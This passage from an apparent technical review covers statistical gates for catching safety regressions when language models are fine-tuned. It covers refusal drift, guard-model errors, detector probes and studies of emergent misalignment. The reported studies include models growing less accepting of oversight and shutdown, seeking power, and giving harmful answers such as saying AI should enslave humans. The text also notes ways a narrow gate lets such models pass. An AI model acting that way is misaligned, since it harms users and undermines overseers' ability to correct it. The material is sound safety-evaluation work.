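The sample sizes above assume that each model gets its own set of requests. A gate can give both models the same ones, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the reason as a formula:

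$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{new}-\text{old}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{new}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{old}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{new},\text{old})$$

Two versions of a model tend to refuse the same requests, so their results have positive covariance, and the difference between their refusal rates varies less when both are tested on the same requests. If each version refuses 95% of the requests and they disagree on 5%, this pairing cuts the number of requests needed almost in half.

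The standard method for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the label changed. Suppose the original model refuses 190 of 200 requests. The updated model complies with 10 that the original refused and refuses 2 that the original answered, so it refuses 182. If the update had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance that 10 or more of the 12 changes would be from refusal to compliance is 1.9%. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 190 with 182 would put the chance at about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

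The result depends on both the net loss and the number of labels that changed. If 17 refusals had disappeared and 9 new ones had appeared, the updated model would still refuse 182 requests, but the chance would be 8%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses McNemar's test to show that adding a claim of legal authority to harmless prompts makes several small models refuse more of them.

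Pairing does not remove the randomness in a model's own answers. Xu and colleagues graded an untrained model twice on maths problems and found that 7.5% of the verdicts changed, even though they chose the most probable token at every step, which should make the output repeatable. Much of the variation came from how the server groups requests. Sending requests one at a time reduced the changed verdicts from 16 in 200 to 4. They did not repeat this test with refusals, but a developer can do so with only two runs of the unchanged model before testing an update. The gate can't work if those two runs differ by as much as its tolerance.

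### No evidence of harm

If a developer blocks an update only when a test finds a statistically significant loss, the gate will accept almost every update when the test set is small, because almost no loss will be significant. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is smaller than the tolerance, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Under this rule, the gate rejects the update when the test set is too small to provide that evidence.

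Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations in September 2026. The simulated update improved 31 of 32 categories but slightly exceeded the tolerated loss in the other. With 512 test cases per category, the rule that tested for significant harm accepted the update in 99.7% of trials. A simple check of whether the measured loss was within the tolerance accepted it in 41%, and the non-inferiority test accepted it in 2.6%.

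A developer may want a separate refusal threshold for each kind of harm, but splitting a test set this way leaves few requests in each category. Suppose a category has 20 requests, and the original model refuses 19 of them. If the updated model refuses only 16 of those 19 and still answers the remaining one, an exact McNemar test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125. A gate that blocks only statistically significant drops would therefore allow the refusal rate to fall from 95% to 80%.

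The usual correction for multiple comparisons makes such a gate even more lenient. With ten categories, it lowers the significance threshold for each category from 5% to 0.5% to limit false alarms. In the example, the model would have to lose 8 refusals instead of 5 to trip the gate. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the harm-seeking rule accepted the bad update in 92.7% of trials with one category and 98.9% with eight.

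A non-inferiority gate needs no correction for the number of categories. A harmful update must pass the test in the category where it does harm, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the tests in other categories can only block it. In the 32-category simulation, adding a correction lowered the acceptance rate for harmful updates from 2.6% to 0.05% but made the gate more likely to block good ones.

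This requires a much larger test set. An update might change the label on 5% of requests, equally often in each direction, and so leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. To have an 80% chance of accepting this update, a gate with a single category and a tolerance of 5 points needs roughly 120 requests. If ten categories must all pass, it needs about 270 requests in each, or 2,700 altogether. With a tolerance of 1 point, even a single category needs about 3,100.

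Zhang and colleagues hit this limit when they tested their gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, the gate rejected every proposed update, even after further training had improved average accuracy. It worked as intended, but a developer would soon be tempted to switch it off. Their other evidence comes from synthetic data, so nobody has yet shown that such a gate can be practical for refusals in a language model.

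A gate should report inconclusive results separately. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, does this by allowing three verdicts, "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". For a refusal gate, this would distinguish an update that has become less safe from one that needs more test requests.

### Estimating the probability of a loss

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, use Bayesian statistics instead. Their gate is for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, and it tests the quality of answers, but it would work in the same way with refusals. If a model passes $k$ of $n$ tests in a category, its true pass rate $p$ has the distribution

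$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)$$

The gate combines the categories using weights and computes the probability that the new version is worse by more than $\delta$, normally 3 points:

$$\text{risk} = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - \delta)$$

It blocks the update if the risk is 80% or more. In the stricter of two profiles, it sends the update to a person if the risk is between 40% and 80%.

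With 200 harmful requests in a single category, a fall from 190 refusals to 184 gives about a 50% chance that the true loss exceeds 3 percentage points, so a person would review the update. A fall from 190 to 188 gives about a 20% chance, and the gate accepts the update.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated updates that lowered the pass rate by 5 percentage points in every category, with 20 to 200 test cases in total. The strict profile accepted 22.2% to 35.1% of these updates, modestly fewer than the 29.3% to 41.8% accepted by a simple gate that allowed any measured loss of up to 3 points. The strict profile also raised many false alarms, blocking or sending to a person 23.8% to 48.6% of updates that changed nothing.

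The more lenient profile, which requires review at a risk of 50%, accepted 29.8% to 43.9% of the bad updates, no better than the simple gate. This is expected, because the risk passes 50% at roughly the point where the measured loss equals $\delta$, so the two gates apply nearly the same rule. A gate that accepted only updates with a risk below 5% would resemble a non-inferiority test and need a similar amount of data.

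The Bayesian gate also treats the two versions' results as independent even when they answer the same questions, which makes the difference look more uncertain than it is. The researchers call this conservative, since uncertain cases tend to go to a person. But for a loss clearly above $\delta$, extra uncertainty lowers the calculated risk and makes the gate less likely to block.

### Repeated attempts

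A 5% error rate applies to one test of one update. If a gate rejects an adapter and the developer keeps adjusting and retesting it on the same requests, some version may eventually pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 updates that were all slightly too harmful. At least one passed an uncorrected test in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the 5% among the candidates, the figure fell to 3.0%. Unlike the correction for categories, this one depends on the number of attempts and makes the gate stricter.

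STABLE can test six scales of an adapter on the same questions, and SafeAnchor retests each repaired model after the first failure. The simplest safeguard is to use one set of requests to search for a good version and a fresh set for the final decision.

Noise also accumulates when a system accepts every update that scores higher than the last. *PACE* (2026) tested this rule with AI agents that revise themselves. Between 33% and 53% of the changes the rule accepted were not real improvements. In one set of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule accepted about 15 changes and the agent ended up less accurate than it began. *PACE* replaces the rule with a sequential test, which adds up evidence case by case and remains valid whenever the developer stops testing. It accepted the one real improvement and none of the false ones. A sequential test could also save effort in a refusal gate,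 since a few requests are enough to detect a model that fails badly.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) argues that limiting the chance of ever accepting a bad update over a long run can block too many good ones, so it limits the expected share of bad updates among those the gate accepts. This may be reasonable for maths or coding skills, where a later update can make up for a loss. It protects refusals less well, because a limit of 5% would still allow about one harmful merge among 20 accepted ones, and every later adapter would train on a model that contains it. It also doesn't protect each kind of harm separately. According to *TAME*, none of the earlier statistical gates it reviewed limits how far a single category can decline over a whole run.

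## Human readers against an automatic safety judge

A larger test set reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct the guard model's labeling errors. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) had people read the answers that a guard model had labeled to measure safety drift.

They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 examples in total). They trained a rank-16 adapter three times with different random seeds. Before and after training, the model answered 291 harmful requests from MultiJail, a public set, in four languages, including Swahili, which was not in the training data. Qwen3Guard labelled the answers, and those it labelled controversial counted as flagged. It also labelled answers to 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

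| Language | Flagged answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Flagged answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% → 7.8% | 71.1% → 65.8% | 1.6% → 5.3% |
| Korean | 5.2% → 17.9% | 59.8% → 49.5% | 5.6% → 11.1% |
| Chinese | 8.6% → 13.0% | 66.3% → 58.2% | 4.8% → 12.3% |
| Swahili | 6.2% → 6.5% | 50.9% → 41.6% | 10.4% → 12.9% |

After seeing the first seed's result, Nikkumbh and colleagues registered three predictions for the other two seeds. They predicted that flagged answers would increase more in Korean than in English, that a repair method would reduce the Korean increase, and that Swahili refusals would fall. All three held with every seed. The change in flagged English answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

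The Korean rate rose even without Korean training data. It reached 18.2% to 18.6% when more English and Chinese examples replaced the Korean ones, and training on 600 English examples alone raised it by 8.0 points.

Korean was not the only vulnerable language. The flagged rate rose by 11.7 points in Thai, another language absent from training. On 200 harmful requests from XSTest, it rose by 11.8 points in Chinese, 10.5 in Korean and 1.8 in English.

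### What the Korean readers found

Four native or fluent readers marked Korean answers from the original model and one fine-tuned version without knowing which model wrote each one. One reader was an author of the paper, and the other three were from outside the team.

| Reader | Requests | Marked unsafe by the reader | Flagged by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first reading | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
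| Author, second reading | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| First outside reader | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Second outside reader | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Third outside reader | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |

The outside readers' counts need weighting, because their sheets included all 53 requests on which the guard's verdict had changed but only some of the other 238. The first outside reader marked 16 more answers unsafe after fine-tuning than before on the 53 requests, and 1 more on 172 of the others. Scaling the second count from 172 requests to 238 gives a total rise of about 17.4 answers out of 291, or 6.0 points. The guard's verdicts gave a rise of 41 answers, or 14.1 points. The other two outside readers' marks gave rises of 10.4 and 9.6 points. All three readers therefore confirmed the drift, at about 40% to 75% of the guard's figure.

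Neither of the author's readings showed a statistically significant rise (p = 0.22 and 0.07). But the two readings covered different requests, so their results can be combined. Together they show a rise of 10 unsafe answers, which is 48% of the guard's count of 21 and well within the outside readers' range. The p-values imply that 12 requests changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a rise, because the author did the second reading only after the first had found nothing significant. Even so, the author's marks look more like a small sample of the same effect than evidence against it.

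The outside readings have weaknesses too. The first reader returned the marks in a form that the registered plan had excluded, and the other two readings were not registered. The second and third readers disagreed fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59. However, both also read answers to 40 English requests and marked slightly fewer unsafe after fine-tuning than before, so they weren't simply reacting against the fine-tuned model's style.

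On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 3 billion parameters, the readers disagreed. The share of Korean answers that the guard marked unsafe rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. The author marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 of 150 after it, and the first outside reader found no significant rise. The other two outside readers found significant rises in unsafe answers, from 9 to 20 and from 7 to 15, on about 50 requests. The author used a much stricter standard than the other readers, marking 57 of 100 shared answers unsafe, while they marked 20 to 29. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite drift "likely but not established".

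### Why the guard's errors did not cancel

If a guard made the same mistakes before and after an update, it would understate the change. Suppose that a share $h$ of the answers is harmful, and that the guard flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The flagged rate is then

$$sh + f(1-h)$$

When $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, the flagged rate changes by $(s-f)$ times the change in $h$, which is never more than the true change. A guard can therefore overstate drift only if its error rates change as the model changes.

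This seems to have happened in Korean. If the author's marks on Tiny Aya are correct, the guard wrongly flagged 4 of 245 safe answers before fine-tuning and 15 of 224 after it. It caught 5 of 11 unsafe answers before and 17 of 20 after. The share of answers it flagged rose by 9.6 percentage points, while the share the author marked unsafe rose by 3.9. If the guard's error rates had stayed the same, the flagged share would have risen by 1.7 points. The counts are small and rely on one person's marks, but they show how a before-and-after comparison can go wrong even with the same guard and the same requests.

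Counting flags on answers to harmless requests is a way to check for this problem without human readers. After fine-tuning, the guard's flag rate on Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmless requests rose by 5.5 points. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point rise on harmful requests leaves 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4), or 57% of the original figure, which is roughly in line with the human readings. In Chinese, the same subtraction leaves no rise, because flags increased by 4.4 points on harmful requests and 7.5 on harmless ones.

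The subtraction is only a rough correction. The harmless requests sound dangerous, so a model that refuses fewer of them may produce more answers that deserve a flag, and nobody read these answers to check. But refusals of the harmless Korean requests fell only from 7.6% to 5.6%, so newly answered requests probably explain just part of the increase.

### Smaller updates and random ones

Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the kind of instructions it trained on from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7, so the loss of safety could have been a side effect of general damage. To check, Nikkumbh and colleagues scaled down one of the adapters without retraining it. They also built two random updates that matched its size in every part of the model.

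| Update | Change in Korean flagged rate | Change in instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune at 25% | +3.8 points | −0.08 |
| Fine-tune at 50% | +5.5 points | −0.24 |
| Fine-tune at 75% | +9.3 points | −0.32 |
| Full fine-tune | +14.1 points | −0.38 |
| First random update | +0.3 points | +0.02 |
| Second random update | −0.3 points | +0.04 |

The random updates did almost nothing, so the direction of the fine-tune must matter as well as its size. Springer and colleagues' null model was meant to reveal this pattern. A gate that limits only the size of an update therefore can't separate damaging updates from harmless ones.

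The results for the scaled updates are less conclusive. With all three adapters scaled to 25%, the Korean rate rose by 4.0 points with no detectable loss of instruction-following ability. Subtracting the change on harmless requests left 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.9, so the remaining rise could be zero. The guard's readings also suggest that a gate such as STABLE is unlikely to remove the drift by shrinking the adapter slightly. Half of the update still produced 39% of the rise. By contrast, Farn and colleagues removed almost all the harmful outputs in one model while keeping at least a tenth of the update.

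A second fine-tune gives better evidence that general damage isn't the whole explanation. Training on one-sentence news summaries in the three languages clearly improved the summaries, but the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points. The guard's flags on harmless Korean requests did not change this time. But the model got worse at general instructions, and no person read these answers.

Repairing the drift involved the familiar trade-off between safety and over-refusal. SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with a set of refusal examples, left the Korean rate 4.4 points above the original. Replay with five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals lowered it to 6.2% with two of the seeds, close to the original 5.2%, but English over-refusal rose from 9.6% to about 15%. Human readers still need to check replay's advantage, because the refusal examples came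 from the same collection as the test requests and the guard may also be more likely to rate an answer as safe if it contains an explicit refusal phrase.

### What an English-only gate would have missed

A gate that counted only flagged answers in English would have recorded a rise of 0.9 points and accepted the model, missing a rise in harmful Korean answers that human readers put at 6 to 10 points. Even a developer who had not trained the model on Korean could have missed this problem, because the drift crossed between languages.

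An English refusal test would have been more useful here. A rule like SafeAnchor's, which allows a 5% relative fall from the original rate, would set the minimum refusal rate at 67.5%, and the model's English rate fell to 65.8%. This drop would have triggered the gate, but the test would not have shown that the loss was about twice as large in Korean.

The guard may also have missed drift in Swahili, where its flagged rate barely changed even though refusals fell by 9.3 points. Its agreement with the team's own Swahili labels was below their 80% standard. When the researchers translated into English the answers the guard had passed and had it judge them again, the total flagged rate was 17.9% for the original model and 25.1% to 29.2% for the fine-tuned versions. This procedure can only add flags, and nobody checked the translations, but the result suggests that poor language coverage can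 hide a regression.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer reason to test every language in use. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning the same model in languages other than English generally made it comply less with harmful requests in English, so a gate that tested only in English could have recorded an improvement.

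Their results also show that compliance rates in English can't simply be adjusted to estimate rates in other languages. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B increased its compliance in English whatever the training language, but increased compliance in the training language in only about half of the cases. The judge saw translations of the non-English answers, so translation errors could have affected some of these rates, but they can't easily explain a fourfold rise.

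### One-letter answers labelled as harmful

Human readers are especially useful when fine-tuning changes the form of an answer, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues showed in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). In a study at Canada's National Research Council, they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions.

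Models fine-tuned on two of the datasets learned to give very short answers. They answered ARC's multiple-choice science questions with one letter and BoolQ's questions with "True" or "False". Some then answered harmful requests in the same way. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, labelled the reply unsafe.

For Qwen3-4B, training on ARC raised the measured harmful-output rate from 27.0% to 48.7%, while accuracy on ARC improved from 78.2% to 86.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the harmful-output rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Most answers from one of the Qwen3-4B versions were incoherent single characters, and Llama Guard had flagged many of them. These models had lost some of their ability to converse, but an answer such as "C" contains no useful instructions for a crime.

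A harmful-output gate would reject such a model for the wrong reason, and a refusal-rate gate could too, because "C" isn't a refusal either. The mistake could also make a repair look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's rate to between 4.5% and 5.8% after ARC training, but it also made the answers more coherent, so some of the apparent safety gain came from fewer false alarms.

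*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) counts an answer as degenerate if it has at most two words, if more than four-fifths of its words are repeats, or if it is long and repetitive enough to compress to less than a fifth of its size. Llama Guard flagged 73% of the degenerate answers and 16% of the others, though the degenerate ones contained no harmful content. Excluding the degenerate answers lowered the harmful-output rate of one Llama-3.2-3B version from 19.0% to 0.5%.

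A gate should report short and repetitive answers separately instead of counting them all as safe, since "Yes" can be a harmful answer to some questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, because Llama Guard flagged more of Qwen3-4B's answers as the text became less coherent. They also suggest asking harmful questions in the format the model learned, since a model trained on multiple choice might choose a harmful option even if it can no longer write a harmful paragraph.

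### Changing the benchmark, the judge or the temperature

Even when a model's answers are coherent, a gate could accept or reject an update depending only on which test requests it uses. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, its harmful-output rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests across 44 topics. But its rate was above the original's on 500 clearly malicious requests from another collection, BeaverTails. The same guard labelled the answers to both sets.

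Changing what the judge measures has a similar effect. The researchers also used a judge that labels whether an answer complies with the request, not whether it is harmful. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can answer some dangerous questions safely. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes over the data while compliance mostly rose. Measured harm often increased early in training and later declined, so the gate's result also depends on when in training a developer runs it.

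Guards can also flag too little. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with blinded human labels on 200 answers, and the judge had missed harm in 13 of the 14 disagreements. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found 10 harmful answers that a different judge had confidently passed, and Qwen3Guard flagged only two of them. A correction based on one guard's errors therefore can't be applied to another.

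Good performance on one model also doesn't guarantee good performance on the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied considerably between models. It used only answers that an automatic judge had already marked harmful, so its sample was harder to judge than ordinary test results. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), by contrast, most judges resisted most changes that affected only how an answer sounded.

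Disagreement on individual answers does not always change the broader result. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between automatic judges of only 0.47 to 0.66, but averages over many answers showed broadly similar trends. Similar trends are weaker evidence that a gate can correctly detect whether one update crossed a narrow threshold.

The settings used to generate answers also cause variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with five seeds each. After four passes over Dolly, one Llama version complied with 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests and another with 82%, although only the seed differed.

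They also tested temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. The higher temperature increased average compliance in every Llama setting but had no clear effect on Mistral. A gate that tests only at 0 can therefore underestimate harm in a product that samples at a higher temperature.

Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times at temperature 0.7 and found that results generally varied more between runs for fine-tuned versions than for the originals. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and responded with xenophobic insults in another. Developers who measure test noise only on the original model may therefore set a gate's tolerance too tightly.

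### Frozen detectors on a changing model

Some safety detectors read a model's activations instead of its answers. They take little compute to run, but updating the model can change the activations they depend on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when developers update the model but not the detector.

Their detector computes a weighted sum of the model's activations while it reads a prompt, and flags the prompt if the sum reaches a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same weights and threshold to updated models of up to 9 billion parameters. Across 18 tests of 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

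In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the detector's false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate fell only once, after an update from one Mistral chat version to the next, but the share of harmful prompts the detector caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Neither failure would have shown up in the AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and in the worst false-alarm case it fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate to about 9% but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the prompts stay in the same order.

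Shire and Kim's alternative estimates the false-alarm rate directly. It scores stored harmless prompts before and after the update and compares

$$G = \frac{P(\text{score} \ge T \text{ after the update})}{P(\text{score} \ge T \text{ before the update})}$$

where $T$ is the fixed threshold. The check estimates both probabilities from the mean and spread of the scores, assuming a bell curve, and raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

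In tests on nine adapter fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, with detectors at different layers, the ranking check flagged 4% of the cases where the real false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and the error-rate check flagged 96%. The error-rate check correctly passed 99% of the undamaged cases. On released model updates, it flagged 92% of the damaged cases and passed 90% of the others, while the ranking check flagged 2% of the damaged cases.

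Most of the damaged cases among the nine fine-tunes came from training on safety data, which disturbed the detector five to seven times as much as training on Alpaca. A gate that repairs refusals with safety examples could therefore disrupt an activation-based detector on the same model. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard classify text, so changes in activations can't affect them directly, but the Korean results show that their error rates can still change with the model's answers.

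Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to within 2% of their target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. The reset needs no new labels, but it doesn't guarantee the old level of detection. In the worst Mistral case, the detector caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. A developer needs labelled harmful prompts to measure this loss.

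## Changes that refusal tests miss

A refusal test covers only how a model responds to harmful requests. An update can leave refusals intact and still change how the model answers ordinary questions, carries out tasks on its own, or behaves in settings the test doesn't use.

### Measuring drift in known doses

In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University published *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which describes a method for measuring such changes and stating how precise the measurement is. The method uses three sets of prompts. The first tests whether the model would turn down money, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require (self-interest), and the second tests whether it would accept being stopped or modified (oversight). Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The third set is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.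 A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not.

Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which each model answered every prompt twice. The model was the same both times, so any difference was noise. Across 40 tests on self-interest, the typical gap was about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two tests, the number expected by chance.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers varied. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

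The method compares the two models' answers prompt by prompt and counts the six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence. With 30 questions, it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer. For the same chance of detection, the shift must be 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable answers, and 11 to 23 points on the 35 harmful requests.

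When a comparison finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports a bound on how large the drift could still be. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. One comparison gave a change of −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. Another gave −4.7 with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2. A significance test would detect no change in either case, but only the first result is reassuring, because the drop in the second could be much larger.

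Kaplan also argues that the labelling model's mistakes cancel out, provided they are the same before and after the update. The Korean answers that misled Qwen3Guard show that the mistakes can differ.

### What one overall score hides

In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, Kaplan compared the original Qwen3.5-9B with a version fine-tuned entirely on harmful advice. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest questions and about 16 on oversight questions, though the oversight result was borderline. If the other five kinds hadn't changed and all seven counted equally, the overall rate would have fallen by about 5 points, which this run could barely have detected.

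Kaplan chose those two kinds of question because their results had changed most. Choosing questions this way tends to exaggerate an effect, so Kaplan wrote new ones for the main experiments. The table shows how often the model gave the aligned answer when it could reason before answering.

| Fine-tuning | Self-interest | Oversight | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
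| Correct advice only | 96.6% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Harmful advice only | 84.5% | 85.8% | 62.3% |

The model trained on correct advice refused 78.6% of harmful requests, down from 87.1%, but was no more self-interested. Refusals and self-interest may therefore change separately, though with only 35 requests, the drop in refusals is within the noise.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found similar differences on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misbehaviour. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, and tracked refusals separately because a model that refuses more often can look better behaved without having improved in other ways. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate differed greatly in which behaviours had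 changed. Each fine-tune used a single random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### The drift that reasoning concealed

Kaplan's main finding concerns models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.5-9B has a setting that turns this on or off, and the table shows the same fine-tuned models in both settings. The first three rows give the change in the aligned rate, in points, relative to the model trained on correct advice. The last row gives a measure of power-seeking, taken from the model's activations, as a share of its shift at the full dose.

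| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Oversight, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
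| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The model looked unchanged with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off its answers became steadily worse as that share increased. The internal readings changed along with the answers given with reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, also drifted, by 19 points when 75% of its training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

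Brief reasoning was enough to reduce the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the model off before it finished. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15 in another run, but that result is less certain.

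At the 75% dose, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, so the aligned answers don't seem to have been masking misaligned reasoning. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning might also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation. If that explanation is right, developers who train on written-out reasoning may not get the same protection.

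Reasoning raised the aligned rate of the model trained on correct advice from 84% to 97%, and differences between models are harder to see near the top of the scale. This ceiling explains part of the effect, but it can't by itself explain why a 30-point drift almost disappears.

### A gate run in one setting

These results are a problem even for a statistically careful gate. Suppose a gate accepts an update only if a non-inferiority test rules out a loss of more than 5 points. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice passes, because the interval puts its loss at no more than 2.9 points. Adding questions would not change this, because the measurement is correct for that setting. But if someone turns reasoning off to save money, the same weights are 30 points less aligned.

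Reasoning may also have hidden ordinary safety drift. After training on correct medical advice alone, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off, but by only about 9 with it on. The exact gap is uncertain because Kaplan had not planned this comparison and it covered only 35 requests.

Testing only with reasoning off has the opposite problem, since it could block an update that behaves well in a product where reasoning always runs. A gate should therefore test every setting that users or operators can choose, including shorter reasoning limits. This more than doubles the number of runs needed, because answers vary more with reasoning off. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change with reasoning off would take 50 to 140 questions on each topic instead of 30.

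How a gate handles unfinished answers can also affect its results. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, then asked again. When a later experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% dose showed a small but detectable drift of about 4 points.

These results come from one reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, and most doses had only one training run. The readings with reasoning on also came from different servers, which can shift them by up to 3 points. A shift of that size is far too small to explain the gap between the settings, but it makes the exact dose at which drift first appears less certain.

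### Emergent misalignment

Training on harmful medical advice made Kaplan's models more self-interested, although nothing in the training data concerned the models' own interests. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and others first reported it in February 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended the work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026).

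Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight test questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when a user said they were bored, the fine-tuned model suggested looking for expired medication to get woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

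Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

The researchers also fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests, in the same way as the attacks described earlier. It complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so a refusal test could miss their misalignment.

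A refusal-rate gate would have blocked the compliant model and probably accepted the insecure-code model. A harmful-output gate that used only harmful requests would have made the same mistake. An over-refusal test uses harmless requests but only counts refusals, so it would pass a reply that recommends a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The simplest fix is to have a guard model also check answers to ordinary, open-ended questions for harm.

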